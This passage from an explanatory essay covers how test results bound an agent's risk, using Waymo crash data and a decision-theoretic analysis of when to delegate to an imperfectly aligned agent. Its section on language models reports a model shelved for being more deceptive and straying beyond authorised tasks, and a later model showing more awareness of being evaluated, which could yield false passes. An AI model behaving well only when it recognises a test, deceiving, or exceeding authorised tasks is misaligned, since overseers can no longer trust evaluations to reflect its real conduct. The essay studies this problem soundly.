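That is strong evidence about the cars as a whole, but it is hard to convert into a risk per crossing because the figures count miles, not encounters with pedestrians. Seven injuries would be one in 39 million encounters if a car meets one pedestrian per mile, but one in 3.9 million if it meets one every ten miles. The break-even risk in the earlier example was one in 42 million.

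Results for a single city can be much weaker. In June, Waymo (2026) cited Atlanta, where its cars had driven 5.4 million miles without a serious crash, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 on average over that distance. But human drivers would also have had about a 30% chance of having none. With three more months of data, the total was 8.6 million miles, still without a serious crash. By the 3/n rule, this shows with 95% confidence only that Waymo's rate is below 0.35 per million miles, while the human rate there is 0.22. Waymo would need about 13.6 million miles in total without a serious crash to show with the same confidence that its cars do better.

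As an outside check, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the US road safety organisation IIHS, examined about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because other companies did not publish their mileage, and it considers current data collection inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion.

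Waymo's comparison excludes freeways. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The company reported no collisions or injuries, so a crash count would have missed these incidents even if it had included freeways.

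### Language models that recognise tests

Tests can also keep a system from being released. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

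OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the later model GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most alignment tests. But its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated.

The 3/n rule assumes that an agent behaves in tests as it does in use. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Then only about 300 of 3,000 clean results are informative about its ordinary behaviour. With 300 results, the rule gives an upper limit of 1 misbehaviour in 100 tasks, rather than 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean results can limit the estimate of how often it misbehaves in use. The designer usually doesn't know what share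 of tests a model recognises, so can't simply correct for it.

A failed test is better evidence than a passed one, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test will tend to produce false passes. GPT-6.1 Astra's results gave OpenAI a reason to hold it back whether or not it could recognise tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's improved workplace results are harder to interpret, because the model may have behaved better, become better at recognising tests, or both.

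### Deciding whether to delegate

No amount of testing will make u identical to U, so the principal has to decide how much misalignment to accept. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, December 2025) sets out when an imperfectly aligned agent is still worth using. This depends on how well aligned the agent is, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach, meaning the decisions and options it has access to.

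They first consider universal delegation, where the principal would rather have the agent decide than choose personally, whatever the decision. If the two share the same values, this requires what they call total trust. On learning that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, the principal must also expect it to be at least t:

E[X | agent's expectation of X ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every t

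If the principal's and the agent's values may differ, the requirement is stricter. Whenever the principal would prefer one action to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it too. The proof takes any pair of actions on which they disagree and constructs a decision in which only those two options matter. The principal would do better to make that decision without the agent. A car that ignores people's fright fails this condition as soon as it has to choose between slowing down and passing close behind someone.

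Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, a principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and will face a bet on it at unknown odds. The agent will put the chance at either 60% or 40%. The principal considers the agent far too cautious, and believes it will certainly rain if the agent says 60% and certainly stay dry if the agent says 40%. The agent will turn down some bets that the principal would accept if they knew its forecast. But it never does worse on average than the principal would without the forecast, so delegation is worthwhile at any odds.

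Another example shows a trade-off between accuracy and alignment. A box contains −5, 3 or 8 points with equal probability, and Alice can open it or leave it. On her own, she does best by always opening it, for an average of 2 points. Bob learns one value that isn't in the box. If he wanted what Alice wants, letting him decide would earn her 2.33 points on average. But Bob also has a private bias, equally likely to be a bonus of 4 for opening the box or a penalty of 3, and this reduces her average to 1.92. She should decide for herself, because his bias lowers her average by slightly more than the third of a point that his information adds.

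Differences in which options people can access can reverse such a result. In a third example, Alice and Bob have the same values and beliefs, but Alice has access to three boxes, while Bob has access to those three and two better ones. If each faces one of their available boxes at random, Alice earns 0.67 points on average and Bob earns 1.90. Alice should therefore delegate to Bob, and she would still gain if he took less than 1.23 points in return.

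Herrmann and colleagues use a score instead of the average payoff, which gives a margin of 1.46. When the agent turns down a good opportunity, their formula counts it twice, once as an error and once as a missing gain. A fee of 1.3 would therefore look acceptable even though it would leave Alice worse off. The same double counting would make a cautious car look worse than it is, so the plain average of U seems the safer measure for choosing a car.

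In the crossing example, suppose (with invented figures) that human drivers hit someone once in 10 million encounters and the car does so once in 100 million. A collision loses 210 million points, so human drivers lose an average of 21 points per encounter and the car loses 2.1. If each fright loses a net 28 points, the car is the better choice unless it frightens people in more than about two-thirds of encounters.

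Outside a school, where drivers are careful, the risk from human drivers might be only 1 in 200 million. Human drivers then lose about 1 point per encounter, and even a car that never hit anyone would score worse than they do if it frightened more than 4% of pedestrians. The principal could reasonably use the car on one street but not on the other.

The size of the advantage also determines how much testing is needed. If the car frightens 10% of people on the ordinary street, it is still the better choice if its collision risk is below about 1 in 11.5 million. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 35 million encounters without a collision, whereas showing that the risk is 1 in 100 million or less would take 300 million.

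An agent with more options may also have much worse ones, and a self-driving car that starts using freeways meets situations that its record on city streets doesn't cover.

Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal who faces many similar decisions could learn from experience whether to delegate, by trying both options and gradually favouring whichever works better. In their simulations, a standard algorithm for this reliably settled on the right choice when payoffs varied little. Collisions are a much harder case because they are rare and extremely costly. Herrmann and colleagues consider this kind of learning less useful as the stakes rise, and recommend working out the expected results beforehand for high-impact decisions.
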